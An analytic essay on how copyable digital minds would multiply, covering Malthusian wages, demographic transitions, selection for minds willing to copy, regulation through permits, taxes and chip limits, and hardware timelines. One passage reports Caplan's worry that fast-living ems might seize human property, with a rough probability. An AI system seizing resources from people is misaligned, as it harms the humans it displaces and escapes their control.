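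Malthus expected famine and disease to reduce an oversized population. A digital population can shrink without losing anyone's file, because a mind that cannot pay for hardware can be stored. Storage is much better than death for that mind only if someone eventually restarts it. Storage and death also have very different effects on wages. After the Black Death, survivors earned more for generations because replacing the dead took so long. Stored minds can return to work within minutes of a wage increase, so digital workers could not expect a similar period of higher wages unless the hardware itself was destroyed.

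The subsistence level can also change. A person needs roughly the same amount of food in every century, but the cost of hosting a copy has been falling quickly. If y₀ falls at a rate f, the population can grow at (growth of A + f) ÷ b with every copy still able to pay for its hosting. Wages in dollars then fall every year, but each copy can buy as much computing as before, so falling wages alone don't show that the copies are worse off.

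The largest difference is who decides whether to reproduce. Bill Woolsey, a reader of Econlib (2016), objected that Malthus's theory rests on the desire for sex and children, and asked why anyone would want ever more ems. When ems belong to someone else, their owners copy them for profit, and competition among owners brings the population to the same equilibrium as competition among parents. A single owner of all the best minds would stop copying earlier to keep prices high.

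Ownership also changes what selection favors. If minds decide about their own copies, the population fills with minds that want to be copied, but if owners decide, as they do for all of today's AI systems, it fills with minds that customers pay for, whatever those minds want. Woolsey also wondered what such an economy would produce, and Hanson answered in the comments on Econlib that a subsistence economy mostly makes what its members need to subsist, which for ems means computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communication.

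### Caplan's objections

Caplan accepts more of the Malthusian argument than his reviews of *The Age of Em* might suggest. He writes on Econlib that the model has been a "colossal failure" for biological humans over the past few centuries, but "finally comes into its own" once minds can be copied like software. His objections mostly concern the speed of growth and the treatment of ems.

Hanson's book assumes that an em economy would double every month. Caplan calls this the book's "single craziest claim" and would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate. He argues that zoning, natural resources and any task that ems do badly could each hold the economy back, and that faster growth runs into more such obstacles. Hanson replied that a skeptic could have said the same before farming or industry, and that the obstacles would delay the em era but not slow it once it began.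 Caplan has the stronger argument against monthly doubling, since even full automation with current technology seems to imply a doubling time of years. But slower growth makes subsistence wages more likely, because it brings income closer to y₀ in the equation above.

Caplan also thinks owners would copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics without much private life, and treat them as slaves. He argues that threats of pain fail with free workers because they quit, but Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and they built a bomb quickly. Owners would know exactly how productive each copy can be, so they could set harsh quotas without wasting workers by demanding the impossible.

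Hanson answered that slavery has been uncommon even where competition was strong, that threats seem to help only with routine physical work, and that the most productive people alive are not docile. He reviewed the research on slavery in *The Future of Slavery*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, and later wrote in *Caplan Debate Status* that he still could not find a reason to expect all ems to be slaves. He added that because the first brain scans would destroy the brain, the first ems would come either from volunteers who expected decent treatment or from people killed against their will.

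At Hanson's suggestion, Caplan checked the claims on five random pages of the book and judged the book 80 percent wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counted 63 percent from the same list, or 31 percent excluding disagreements that depend on ems being robot-like. The dispute is hard to settle with existing evidence. As Caplan points out, Hanson relies on studies of workers who could leave. Caplan relies heavily on one group of scientists. Neither source covers workers whose employers can edit their minds or rerun the same morning with a different incentive.

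Both outcomes are compatible with a wage equal to hosting cost, but they differ in who controls the copy's time and how it feels to be a copy.

Caplan's last worry is that ems might seize the property of biological humans. Humans would own most of the wealth, but ems could live through about a hundred generations in one human year. If each generation had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, the chance over the year would be about 40 percent. Hanson had called a comfortable human retirement only "a reasonable hope" and said he could offer little assurance beyond the first year or two.

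### What a subsistence wage means

In this model, subsistence is the income at which the population stops growing. Kremer notes that it can be higher than the minimum needed to survive and can differ between countries. For example, it is high if most parents want only two children unless they are rich.

In a 2009 Econlib post, Caplan uses the same idea to defend life in a crowded future. He agrees with Hanson that incomes must eventually fall if some people keep inheriting a wish for large families. But he argues that children would then be expensive relative to everything else. People who spent all their money raising two children would still have excellent art, science and entertainment, and anyone who had one child instead of two could buy an enormous amount of fun. The descendants of people who made that choice would be outnumbered but would not die out.

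A copy that earns only its hosting cost can likewise have a pleasant life. Its income covers running its mind and perhaps a virtual room, and a beautiful room may cost hardly more to run than an ugly one. Hanson's poor ems work most of the time but do not go hungry or get sick, and poverty carries less shame because nearly everyone is poor. Caplan answered that owners could threaten ems with hunger and sickness to make them work harder. A copy with low wages and no savings also cannot refuse bad work for long, and Hanson wrote in 1994 that someone could torture an upload without leaving physical evidence. The wage determines how much computing a copy can buy, but whether its life is good depends more on its design, its work and its legal protection.

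Even small savings could give a copy some independence while hosting costs keep falling. If hosting costs halve every two years, running forever would cost only as much as 2.9 years of hosting at today's price, even if the savings earn no interest. A copy that managed to save three years of expenses at that price could retire. This holds only while costs keep falling, and a hardware shortage would interrupt the decline.

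A society of subsistence workers can also be very rich. If 100 billion copies each earned 10 cents an hour, exactly their hosting cost, they would together earn about $88 trillion a year. If owners of land and other scarce resources received a third of total output, as in Kremer's generous estimate for land, they would get another $44 trillion. Divided equally among eight billion humans, that would be $5,500 a year for each person without any work. The typical mind would still live at subsistence, because humans would be only 7 percent of the population. And if a few companies owned the resources, most humans would receive none of the $44 trillion and would have to compete for work at 10 cents an hour.

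## Whether copyable minds would go through a demographic transition

People in rich countries could feed far more children than they have. Their birth rates fell while their incomes rose, which is the opposite of what the Malthusian model predicts. If digital minds also came to want fewer copies as they got richer, their numbers might level off before hardware ran out.

### How human birth rates fell

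Life expectancy in England rose from 33 years in the 1740s to 40 in the 1840s, according to *Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1997). Families stayed large, so the population grew quickly. *The Global Decline in Human Fertility* puts the UK population at 5 million in 1700, over 9 million in 1801 and over 30 million by the end of the 19th century. Fertility in England and Wales peaked in 1871. Yearly births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 then fell from 153.6 in the 1870s to 109.0 in the first decade of the 20th century.

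The decline has since spread to nearly every country. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives world fertility as 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. More than half of all countries are below 2.1, the level that keeps a population constant in the long run without migration. *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States* (Chamie, 2026) reports that US fertility has reached a record low of 1.6. At that rate, each generation is about three-quarters the size of the one before. In Singapore, one of Asia's richest countries, fertility fell in ten years from 1.24 to 0.87, a rate that makes each generation about 40 percent as large as the last.

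The United Nations expects world population to peak at 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056. They think humanity is probably already below replacement fertility. Recent data support the earlier peak, since 37 countries recorded 9.3 percent fewer births than the United Nations had projected.

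Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find none of the usual explanations for falling fertility satisfactory, because fertility is now falling fastest in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women. They suggest that modern life itself makes a third child expensive and makes it easier to have no children. They also point out that "nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1."

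### Which causes would still apply to copies

*Demographic, epidemiological, and health transitions* describes falling mortality as the start of the transition and, in the general view, the most influential cause of lower fertility. When more children survive, parents need fewer births to have the family they want. This cannot be the whole explanation, because life expectancy in England had been rising for over a century when fertility peaked. Among digital minds, this cause disappears because a mind with a backup doesn't need to make spare copies in case some die.

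Contraception would not change much either. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) quotes Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's abstract and suggests that contraception may matter more than they allow, because access to it has spread slowly and unevenly. But digital minds would have complete control over copying from the beginning, since nobody makes a copy as a side effect of something else. The nearest equivalent of an unplanned birth is the theft of a copy. In his 1994 essay on uploads, Hanson warned that a mind who lost one copy to pirates might end up with millions of illicit copies working as slaves.

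Economists put more weight on education. Gary Becker argued that parents choose between having many children and investing more in each one. Galor and Weil add that faster technological change makes schooling more valuable. When farming methods stay the same for generations, children can learn them by watching their parents, but when methods keep changing, people who can work things out for themselves do better. Average schooling in England and Wales rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–05 to 9.1 for those born in 1897–1906. *Education rather than age structure brings demographic dividend* cites evidence from Prussia and Ireland that education and falling fertility each caused the other.

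In Galor and Weil's model, raising and educating children takes only time. Once parents earn comfortably more than they need to survive, they spend a fixed share of their time on children, so

children per parent = share of time spent on children ÷ time needed per child

Suppose each child has one parent, parents spend 30 percent of their time on children, and basic care takes 15 percent of a parent's time per child. Each parent then has two children, and the population doubles every generation. If education takes another 15 percent per child, each parent has one child, and the population stops growing. Wages do not affect the number of children in this model because a raise increases a parent's income and the cost of an hour away from work in the same proportion.

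Copying removes the trade-off between numbers and education:

cost of children = number × (care + education)

cost of copies = education + number × hosting cost

One course of training serves every copy made afterwards. Training that costs $10 million adds $10,000 to the cost of each copy if there are a thousand copies, and $10 if there are a million. Better training also makes each copy worth more, so a rise in the value of education should lead to more copies, whereas among humans it led to fewer children.

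Parents' time would also stop limiting reproduction. Galor and Weil mention earlier research in which higher pay for women reduces fertility by making time away from work more expensive. Making a copy takes almost none of its maker's time, so the limit would be money instead. Hosting a copy costs the same whoever pays for it, so a mind whose income doubles could support twice as many copies. This would restore the link between income and reproduction that broke in the 19th century.

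According to another theory that Galor and Weil cite, the net flow of money from parents to children grows as countries develop, and in poor societies it may even run from children to parents. A copy can start earning immediately and could share its wages with its maker, which would give the maker a financial reason to make more copies.

Of the causes of the demographic transition, the spread of small-family norms is the most likely to apply to digital minds. People learn how many children to want from friends, neighbors and the media as well as from their parents. Itao (2026), in *Two universal pathways in demographic transition*, notes that a preference for small families can spread through social learning even if it reduces the number of descendants. Digital minds that talk to one another could pick up a preference for few copies in the same way, but it would affect their numbers only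 if they decided how many copies were made.

### Minds that decide on their own copies

A mind that controls its own copying would have reasons to limit it. A copy competes with the original for work. If they share their savings, each has half as much, and they cannot both have the same house, job or spouse. Hanson compares the decision to a parent's choice about having a child. The original weighs the cost of a copy, the life the copy could afford and the value of having someone so similar around. He thinks it is hard to predict whether uploads would want copies more or less than people now want children.

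A rich mind could also buy speed instead of copies. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that a mind can use extra hardware to run faster and gain subjective time, at a roughly proportional cost until it nears the technology's limits. Suppose a mind can afford 100 times the hardware it needs to run at normal speed. It could support 99 copies or live through a century in one calendar year. If most minds preferred speed, the population could go through a demographic transition and stop growing while its demand for chips and electricity kept rising.

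A demographic transition could take effect much faster among copyable minds than among people. Human populations keep growing for decades after families become small, because large generations born earlier are still reaching the age to have children. The United Nations attributes 79 percent of expected world population growth through 2054, or about 1.4 billion people, to this momentum. Copies have no childhood, so their population would stop growing as soon as every mind stopped wanting more copies.

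### Copies made for profit

When a company owns the minds and copies them for profit, the minds' views on family size make no difference. The company does not give up time or divide an inheritance, as human parents do. Under the hiring rule, the number of copies might level off because customers had enough of them, but rising incomes would tend to raise it. If there are too few copies, the profit from adding more leads the company to make them, an economic force that human fertility lacks.

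Minds that own themselves but borrow to pay for their copies could end up in much the same position, because lenders would favor minds that agree to make more copies.

Owners might produce the reverse of a demographic transition, with birth and death rates far higher than any human society has had. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to lead owners to erase obsolete minds often and use their hardware for newer ones. In a population of constant size, the yearly birth rate per 1,000 members is 1,000 divided by the average lifespan in years. If owners replaced every copy after three months, the rate would be 4,000 per 1,000, compared with around 50 per 1,000 for humans before the transition. Owners of 100 million running copies would then create and delete 400 million copies each year without any growth in the population. Whether replacing a copy amounts to a death depends on how one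 counts individuals, but the hardware needed at any moment is the same either way.

### One willing mind among a million

If digital minds decide for themselves whether to copy, nearly all of them have to refrain to hold numbers down. Suppose only one of a million minds is willing to copy itself, and its lineage doubles every month. Since 2^20 is about 1.05 million, that lineage catches up with the rest in about 20 months. The last column of the table shows how many minds the hardware could run if it started exactly full and its capacity grew 1.7-fold a year, the rate that chip packaging seems to allow.

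| Month | Willing minds | Their share | All minds, if hardware is unlimited | Room on the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% | 1.00 million | 1.0 million |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 1.00 million | 1.6 million |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3% | 1.03 million | 1.9 million |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 51% | 2.05 million | 2.4 million |
| 25 | 33.6 million | 97% | 34.6 million | 3.0 million |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 99.9% | 1.07 billion | 3.8 million |

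Suppose one mind in a million is willing to keep copying itself, its lineage doubles every month, and the other minds make no copies. After 15 months, the total population has grown by only 3 percent, and a demographer might reasonably conclude that these minds had completed their demographic transition. Five months later, the lineage is as large as the rest of the population. The doubling time affects this timing much more than the starting share does. If only one mind in a billion were willing, the lineage would need ten more months to reach that point, but if it doubled once a year, it would need 20 years.

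The same argument applies to people, but on a far longer timescale. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in North America that averaged nine children per family for a century. A group that started as one person in a million and grew 4.5-fold every 28 years would take about 260 years to equal a constant population around it if all its children stayed, and about 300 years if a fifth left in each generation.

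### Whether high fertility spreads among people

People from large families tend to have slightly larger families themselves. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) reviews estimates that genes account for 20 to 40 percent of the variation in family size in countries that have completed the transition. Among Danes born in 1968–69, the 8.8 percent who had at least four siblings had 15.1 percent of the children born to the group by the end of 1994. But the Danes were at most 26 by then, so those from large families may just have started having children earlier.

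Collins and Page replaced the United Nations' assumption that fertility settles around a long-term average with an equation from animal breeding:

change in fertility per generation = heritability × (average size of the families children grow up in − average number of children per woman)

The expression in parentheses is positive because large families contain more children. If half of women have no children and half have four, the average woman has two, but every child grows up in a family with four children. Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, which makes the average child's family exactly one child larger than the average woman's. At a heritability of 0.3, fertility therefore rises by 0.3 children per generation, enough to go from 1.8 to 2.1 in about 30 years.

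Collins and Page forecast world fertility of 2.21 children per woman at the end of the century instead of 1.82, and a population of 12.4 billion in 2100 instead of 11.3 billion. The data have since moved the other way, and the United Nations now expects only 10.2 billion people in 2100. Collins and Page had warned that new ways of life could delay the recovery. One of them, replying to Hanson on Overcoming Bias, agreed it was fair to ask whether fertility would rise above replacement at all.

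Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, model culture directly. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* explains that 80 percent of the people in this model start with an inherited preference for small families, which they can act on only after a low-fertility lifestyle appears. Fertility falls as this lifestyle spreads, then recovers because people who still prefer large families leave more descendants. It can stay low only if new lifestyles that reduce fertility keep appearing quickly.

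The best counterargument is in Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*. Let F be the number of daughters that a woman in a high-fertility group has, and p the chance that a daughter keeps her mother's preference. If nobody joins from outside, the group grows only if

p × F > 1

If women in a high-fertility group average 1.2 daughters, and each daughter has an 80 percent chance of keeping the group's preference for larger families, then each woman has an average of 0.96 daughters who keep it. The group therefore shrinks even though its families are above replacement size. Arenberg and colleagues show that the whole population can shrink even when some children of low-fertility parents join the high-fertility group. In their example, a quarter of those children join, low-fertility women average 0.33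 daughters, and the population eventually falls by about 1.3 percent per generation.

High-fertility groups are also having fewer children than they used to. Arenberg and colleagues compared women born between 1950 and 1989 in 48 mostly developing countries, which account for about 60 percent of the world's births. In all but two of the countries, later generations had fewer children by age 30. The same was true in all 16 groups of Indian women, divided by region, religion, education, and urban or rural residence. In the United States, religious women have more children than other women, but fertility fell by about 20 percent in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell, from 57 percent in 1988 to 43 percent in 2019.

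The link between parents' and children's family size is weak in most studies and does not always get stronger over time. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that in France the link was half as strong among women born in the 1960s as among those born in the late 1920s. Selection for high fertility is probably real, but so far cultural change has easily outpaced it. Nobody knows whether that will remain true over the several generations that selection would need to take effect.

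### What could hold a willing lineage back

Copying weakens the main objection to the human selection argument. An exact copy starts with its original's preferences, so p is close to 1 at first, and F can be as large as hardware allows. Suppose a fifth of the willing minds changed their views and stopped copying each month. The willing population would then grow 1.6-fold a month instead of doubling. It would match the number of unwilling minds, including those who had changed their views, in about 32 months instead of 20. To stop a lineage that doubles every month, more than half of its members would have to change their views each month.

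Shared norms could have that effect if they were persuasive enough. All 16 groups of Indian women moved in the same direction, and digital minds that read and discuss the same things might converge even faster. But if someone stored a willing mind before it adopted the new norm, they could restart it from that file, which human families cannot do. For the norm to work, each restarted mind would have to adopt it again, or everyone who could restart one would have to accept it.

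Exact copying can also preserve restraint about copying, because selection needs differences and copies of a thousand reluctant originals would all begin reluctant. If one person in a million were willing to be copied without limit, a random thousand people would have only about a 0.1 percent chance of including one. Hanson thinks that once the most willing originals dominate, further change depends on how far a mind's values drift with age or adapt to extreme circumstances. Drift could eventually produce a willing mind even in a reluctant population. The first originals are also unlikely to be a random sample, because investors would search for people who wanted to be copied, and AI developers could train a system to be willing. Restraint would then last only until someone created a willing mind, and preventing that would probably require enforcement.

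Scarce hardware limits every lineage, however willing its members are to copy themselves. In the table, the willing minds reach parity on schedule because there is still spare hardware to run them. The hardware fills up about two weeks later, and from then on the total population can double only every 16 months, as fast as new hardware arrives. If the original million reluctant minds could afford to keep their hardware, they would still make up about 7 percent of the population after five years. If they had to compete with the willing minds to rent it, most of them might lose it. In either case, selection would mainly determine which minds filled the hardware, and factories and power plants would set the pace of growth.

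## Laws and owners' decisions that could limit copying

Selection favors minds that are willing to be copied, so limits on copying would probably need to be enforced. Whoever controls a mind's file or the hardware it runs on can refuse to make a copy, and governments can restrict both the files and the hardware.

### Who decides that a copy is made

The leading AI laboratories keep their best models closed. Customers can start as many sessions as they pay for, but the file stays on computers that the developer or its partners control. The developer can raise prices, ration access or switch the model off. Without close competitors, it would also run fewer copies than the hiring rule implies, because each extra copy lowers the price of all the others. Its revenue is A × N^(1−a), so it stops adding copies when

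(1 − a) × A × N^(−a) = c

If a is 1/3, the developer charges 1.5 times the hosting cost and runs about 30 percent as many copies as competing owners would. When hosting costs fall, the population grows at the same rate as it would under competing owners, but from a lower starting point.

Other developers publish their models' parameters, or weights, and cannot take them back. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago a closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Using a different index, Epoch AI finds that the lag has averaged four months since January. The true gap could be longer, because the developers of closed models may have had equally good private models earlier.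 Even so, if they stopped selling access to their models, equally capable models would be available to copy within months, as long as other developers kept releasing weights.

Running an open model still takes expensive equipment. The smallest practical Nvidia setup for Kimi K3 has eight B300-class chips, which would cost roughly $500,000 based on Epoch AI's estimate of hardware costs. Once the model is loaded, the chips have enough memory left for about 30 agents with 25-gigabyte caches. While chips are scarce, a new open model mostly replaces copies of other models on the same hardware. It raises the total number of copies only if it needs less hardware per copy.

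Open weights can also come with conditions. Moonshot AI's license for the earlier Kimi K2 only required large businesses to display the model's name (Willison 2026). For K3, Moonshot also requires a separate agreement with companies that sell access to models and have revenue above $20 million in any 12 months. The blog Interconnected notes that almost all cloud platforms that resell models exceed that threshold. According to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026), Moonshot was seeking up to 30 percent of the revenue from K3 services. If it took the full 30 percent and customers bore the whole charge, prices would rise to 1.43 times the hosting cost, and if *a* is 1/3, people would want only about a third as many copies.

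A digital mind could decide for itself whether to make copies only if the law let it control its own file, keep its earnings and rent hardware. Suppose it earns $12 an hour, hosting costs $10 an hour, and it can rent hardware by the week. After five weeks it would have saved enough to pay for a copy's first week of hosting, and the copy could then pay for its own hosting out of its wages. If every copy did the same, the population would double every five weeks until wages fell to $10 an hour or hardware ran out.

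Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, doubt that a mind's consent is enough protection, because if employers want compliant workers, one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass". In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson predicts that some brain emulations would let anyone copy them freely. Anyone with the hardware could then decide whether to make copies, as with open-weight models.

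### Equal support for every new mind

Shulman and Bostrom argue that copying could produce centuries' worth of population growth in a fraction of a human lifetime. Manufacturers can keep building hardware as long as its output covers their costs, so even a few minds could multiply until some other constraint stopped them. Such growth would create a problem for any government that promises every mind the same support.

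Suppose a world government distributes $10 trillion a year equally among eight billion people, so each receives $1,250. Digital minds then become entitled to equal shares, and hosting one costs $100 a year. Anyone can create a mind that lives entirely on its payment, so the number of recipients can rise until the payment falls to $100. By then there are 100 billion recipients, 92 billion of them digital, and the payment is far too small to keep a human alive. Doubling the budget would eventually double the number of recipients to 200 billion, with each still receiving $100. This is why Shulman and Bostrom call the claims of such a population "effectively insatiable".

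Dividing the money according to how much good it would do would leave humans even worse off, because the money that keeps a person alive for a day might pay to run a digital mind for a year. Shulman and Bostrom see two ways to avoid this: favor humans over minds with an equal or stronger moral claim, or restrict how fast digital minds reproduce.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that rules people would accept for humans who could reproduce very quickly or duplicate themselves may also be acceptable for digital minds. They imagine that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would probably limit the machine's use, since a few enthusiasts could bankrupt the welfare system. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to cover a child's needs, or obtain one of a limited number of permits. If people could duplicate themselves, the law might make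 them share their vote with their duplicates, so that nobody could win an election by making copies.

In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman add that a universal safety net would require such rules "in the short run rather than the very long run". They also argue that the law should stop companies and states from creating minds whose lives would go badly, because these creators may lack a parent's sympathy.

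The budget argument applies only to minds legally entitled to public support. Copies without this entitlement cost the treasury nothing, however many a company makes. A government could also limit support to minds created with its permission. That would protect the budget without limiting the population, but unapproved copies would have nothing to live on once they lost their jobs.

### Permits, endowments and taxes

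A permit system requires a definition of one copy and a way to count copies. Owners could get around a simple count by running fewer, faster copies on the same hardware. They could also start thousands of copies for a few days and delete them before the next inspection.

A strict limit makes cheating more profitable. In the earlier hiring example, where a is 1/3 and hosting costs $10 an hour, owners run a million copies. If a government issued only 125,000 permits, the last permitted copy would earn $20 an hour. Each hidden copy would earn about $10 an hour more than it costs to host, or $87,600 a year.

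Catching such copies would require inspecting private computers, which Bostrom and Shulman think society must be able to do. They suggest using a digital inspector, with source code everyone could check, that reports any crime and then discards its memories of everything else. They acknowledge that cryptography might make some activity easier to hide. They also suggest limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, which would remove one motive for making them but leave the financial motive of $87,600.

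A required endowment, like Shulman and Bostrom's bond, would make anyone who creates a copy set aside money for its future. At $1 an hour, hosting a copy costs $8,760 a year. If that cost halves every two years, about $25,000 will pay for hosting indefinitely. If it never falls and the fund earns 3 percent interest, the endowment has to be $292,000. Regulators would have to guess how hosting costs will change. If they required only $25,000 and the cost didn't fall, the money would run out in about three years.

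An employer that keeps copies for years could fairly easily afford a $25,000 retirement endowment for each. One that replaces them every three months would pay about $100,000 a year for each position, so the rule would discourage rapid turnover far more than it would limit the number of workers. It could even increase the number of running copies, because retired copies would keep running. Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, proposes running retired emulations at a thousandth of normal speed, which would cut the endowment to about $25 and remove most of the deterrent.

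A tax's effect depends heavily on its form. The table shows how many copies owners would want to run, assuming enough hardware is available. It uses the same numbers as the permit example, with A growing 2 percent a year and hosting costs halving every two years.

| Year | No tax | Tax of 50% of hosting cost | Tax of $5 per copy per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| 4 | 81 million | 24 million | 3 million |
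| 8 | 6.6 billion | 2 billion | 9.1 million |
| 12 | 539 billion | 160 billion | 15 million |

The percentage tax on computing bills cuts the population by 70 percent but leaves its growth rate unchanged, so the population reaches any given size only about 13 months later. The fixed tax per copy makes up more of each copy's cost as hosting gets cheaper, so growth eventually slows to about 6 percent a year. But the fixed tax also brings back the problem of counting copies, which the percentage tax avoids.

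When hardware is scarce, a small tax would mostly reduce chip owners' profits, because owners would rather accept a lower price than leave chips idle. The tax would slow growth later by making new chips less profitable.

Hanson prefers taxing copies to forbidding them, because the proceeds could compensate people whose wages fall. He acknowledges that this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich, if wealth is measured per copy. He warns that especially heavy taxes on uploads could be unwise, since sharply segregated groups are more likely to rebel.

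### Limits on hardware and bans on copying

Regulators could enforce a limit on chips or data centers without counting minds. By the earlier estimate for Kimi K3, a million frontier agents would need about 94,000 GB300 chips and 320 megawatts, and a site that size is hard to hide. An eight-chip server with 30 agents draws only about 27 kilowatts and could fit in an ordinary commercial building. Inspectors could therefore find large populations much more easily than small ones.

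A hardware limit restricts copying less as minds become more efficient. If better software and smaller models keep reducing the computing power each copy needs by about tenfold a year, a fixed stock of chips could run ten times as many equally capable copies after a year. Owners could also move chips from other uses to running minds. To keep the number of copies constant, a government would have to keep lowering the limit, which would also take hardware away from research, image generation and other uses of AI chips.

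A complete ban on copying would be simpler to define, since any second running copy would break it. But it would have to be enforced against everyone who had already downloaded an open model. Hanson argues that delay would make the eventual transition more sudden and more unequal, because computers would be cheaper by then and the first uploads could multiply faster. If the stock of chips grew 1.7-fold a year during a five-year ban, there would be about 14 times as much hardware at the end as at the start. Companies would probably build fewer chips under a ban, since running AI models is a major use for them, so the increase would be smaller.

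### The pressure to defect

Any government that restricts copies loses some output and tax revenue to governments that do not. In his 1994 essay, Hanson argued that without a world government or strong international agreements, some country would allow uploads, so a ban elsewhere would only delay the transition. Even a world government might fail to detect secret copying. In his 2012 talk, he said that "only very draconian intervention globally" could prevent the fall in wages that a population explosion would cause. He told io9 that places with permissive rules "would soon dominate the world".

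How soon a permissive country could have as many digital minds as the rest of the world depends on how fast copies can multiply. Suppose it starts with 1 percent of the world's digital minds while numbers elsewhere stay constant. If its population doubles every month, as Hanson imagines, it equals the rest of the world's in less than seven months. If it grows 1.7-fold a year, the rate chip packaging seems to allow, that takes almost nine years. In that time, other governments could notice, negotiate and stop selling the country chips.

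The strongest argument that limits could be enforced is that chip production is concentrated in a few countries. An agreement among the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would cover nearly the whole supply of EUV machines, AI chips and high-bandwidth memory. Ownership is concentrated too, with five American companies holding about 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025. The other 29 percent was roughly 4 million H100-equivalents, enough to run a large population of digital minds, but its owners would need new chips as the old ones wore out.

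Hanson's argument is stronger against laws on copying than against limits on hardware, because a country can change its copying laws in a day but would need years to build its own supply of advanced chips. However, it would be difficult to persuade the countries that make chips to give up the export income. A lasting embargo would also give excluded countries a strong reason to build their own factories.

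### Rules in 2025 and 2026

The main new laws on AI models regulate developers according to how much computation they used for training. The European Union's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, is stricter for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Neither law limits how many copies of a model a company may run.

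In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 started a debate about whether the United States should ban Chinese open-weight models, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026). A ban could keep American companies from using K3, but they could still run copies of other models on the same chips. China Money Network reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was also considering sanctions on Moonshot. He objected to Chinese companies training models on the outputs of American ones, not to the number of copies being run. Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from this practice.

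US export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China. As long as chips are scarce, a chip that a Chinese company cannot buy goes to someone else, so the controls mainly affect where copies run. Chinese companies may also get around the controls. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with export-controlled GB300 chips and of using such chips in Thailand, possibly for training.

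Restrictions on data centers, such as the ban in Lordstown and the Texas audit, can slow growth by delaying new capacity or moving it elsewhere. They apply to buildings and grid connections, so once a data center is running, its owner can fill it with as many copies as the hardware can hold.

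## What it would take to reach a trillion minds

If no government limits copying, hardware determines how soon a trillion digital minds could be running. A trillion would be about 120 for every living person.

### The hardware sum

Carlsmith thought 10^15 FLOP/s more likely than not to be enough for brain-level performance. At that figure, a trillion minds need

10^12 minds × 10^15 FLOP/s per mind = 10^27 FLOP/s

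Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. One H100 has a peak speed of about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, so all these chips together could reach 4 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Running a trillion minds would take 25,000 times as much, or between 14 and 15 doublings.

The wait until the hardware is large enough is

years = ln(missing factor) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

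Juniewicz and You (2026) estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that new computing power is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock grows at the same rate, reaching a trillion minds would take about 11 years from the end of 2025 (10.13 ÷ 0.916).

Li found that the world's AI computing power grew 2.6-fold in the most recent year, which would bring total sales to about 52 million H100-equivalents, or 10^23 FLOP/s, by the end of 2026. Reaching a trillion minds would then require computing power to grow another 10,000-fold, which is a little over 13 doublings and would take ten years. The expected date is still around the start of 2037, because growth in 2026 roughly matched the trend.

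Better software would shorten the wait. *Futures with Digital Minds* cites an Epoch AI estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Combined with 2.5-fold annual growth in hardware, this means the population could grow 7.5-fold a year. Growing at that rate from the end of 2025, it would reach a trillion around the end of 2030. If a mind still needs 10^15 FLOP/s at the end of 2026, the population would reach a trillion in mid-2031 instead.

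All of these dates assume that every AI chip in the world runs only digital minds. The table drops that assumption and also varies the computing power per mind. Its projections start from a world total of 10^23 FLOP/s at the end of 2026.

| FLOP/s per mind | Share of chips running minds | Missing factor | Years, hardware growth only | Years, with threefold software gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 100% | 100 | 5 | 2.3 |
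| 10^13 | 1% | 10,000 | 10 | 4.6 |
| 10^15 | 100% | 10,000 | 10 | 4.6 |
| 10^15 | 1% | 1 million | 15 | 6.9 |
| 10^17 | 100% | 1 million | 15 | 6.9 |
| 10^17 | 1% | 100 million | 20 | 9.1 |

A hundredfold error in either input moves the date by five years if only hardware improves, and by a little over two years if software improves too. Even very large uncertainty about what a mind needs therefore changes the date by years rather than centuries, as long as growth continues.

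The table also assumes that chips run at their peak speed. OpenAI's chips for running models averaged about an eighth of their peak speed. Running at that rate would add 2.3 years to the hardware-only times and one year to the others.

An estimate based on memory gives a similar answer. The high-bandwidth memory shipped from 2025 through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier agents, so a trillion would need 6,000 to 30,000 times as much. At 2.5-fold annual growth, that would take 9 to 11 years from the end of 2027.

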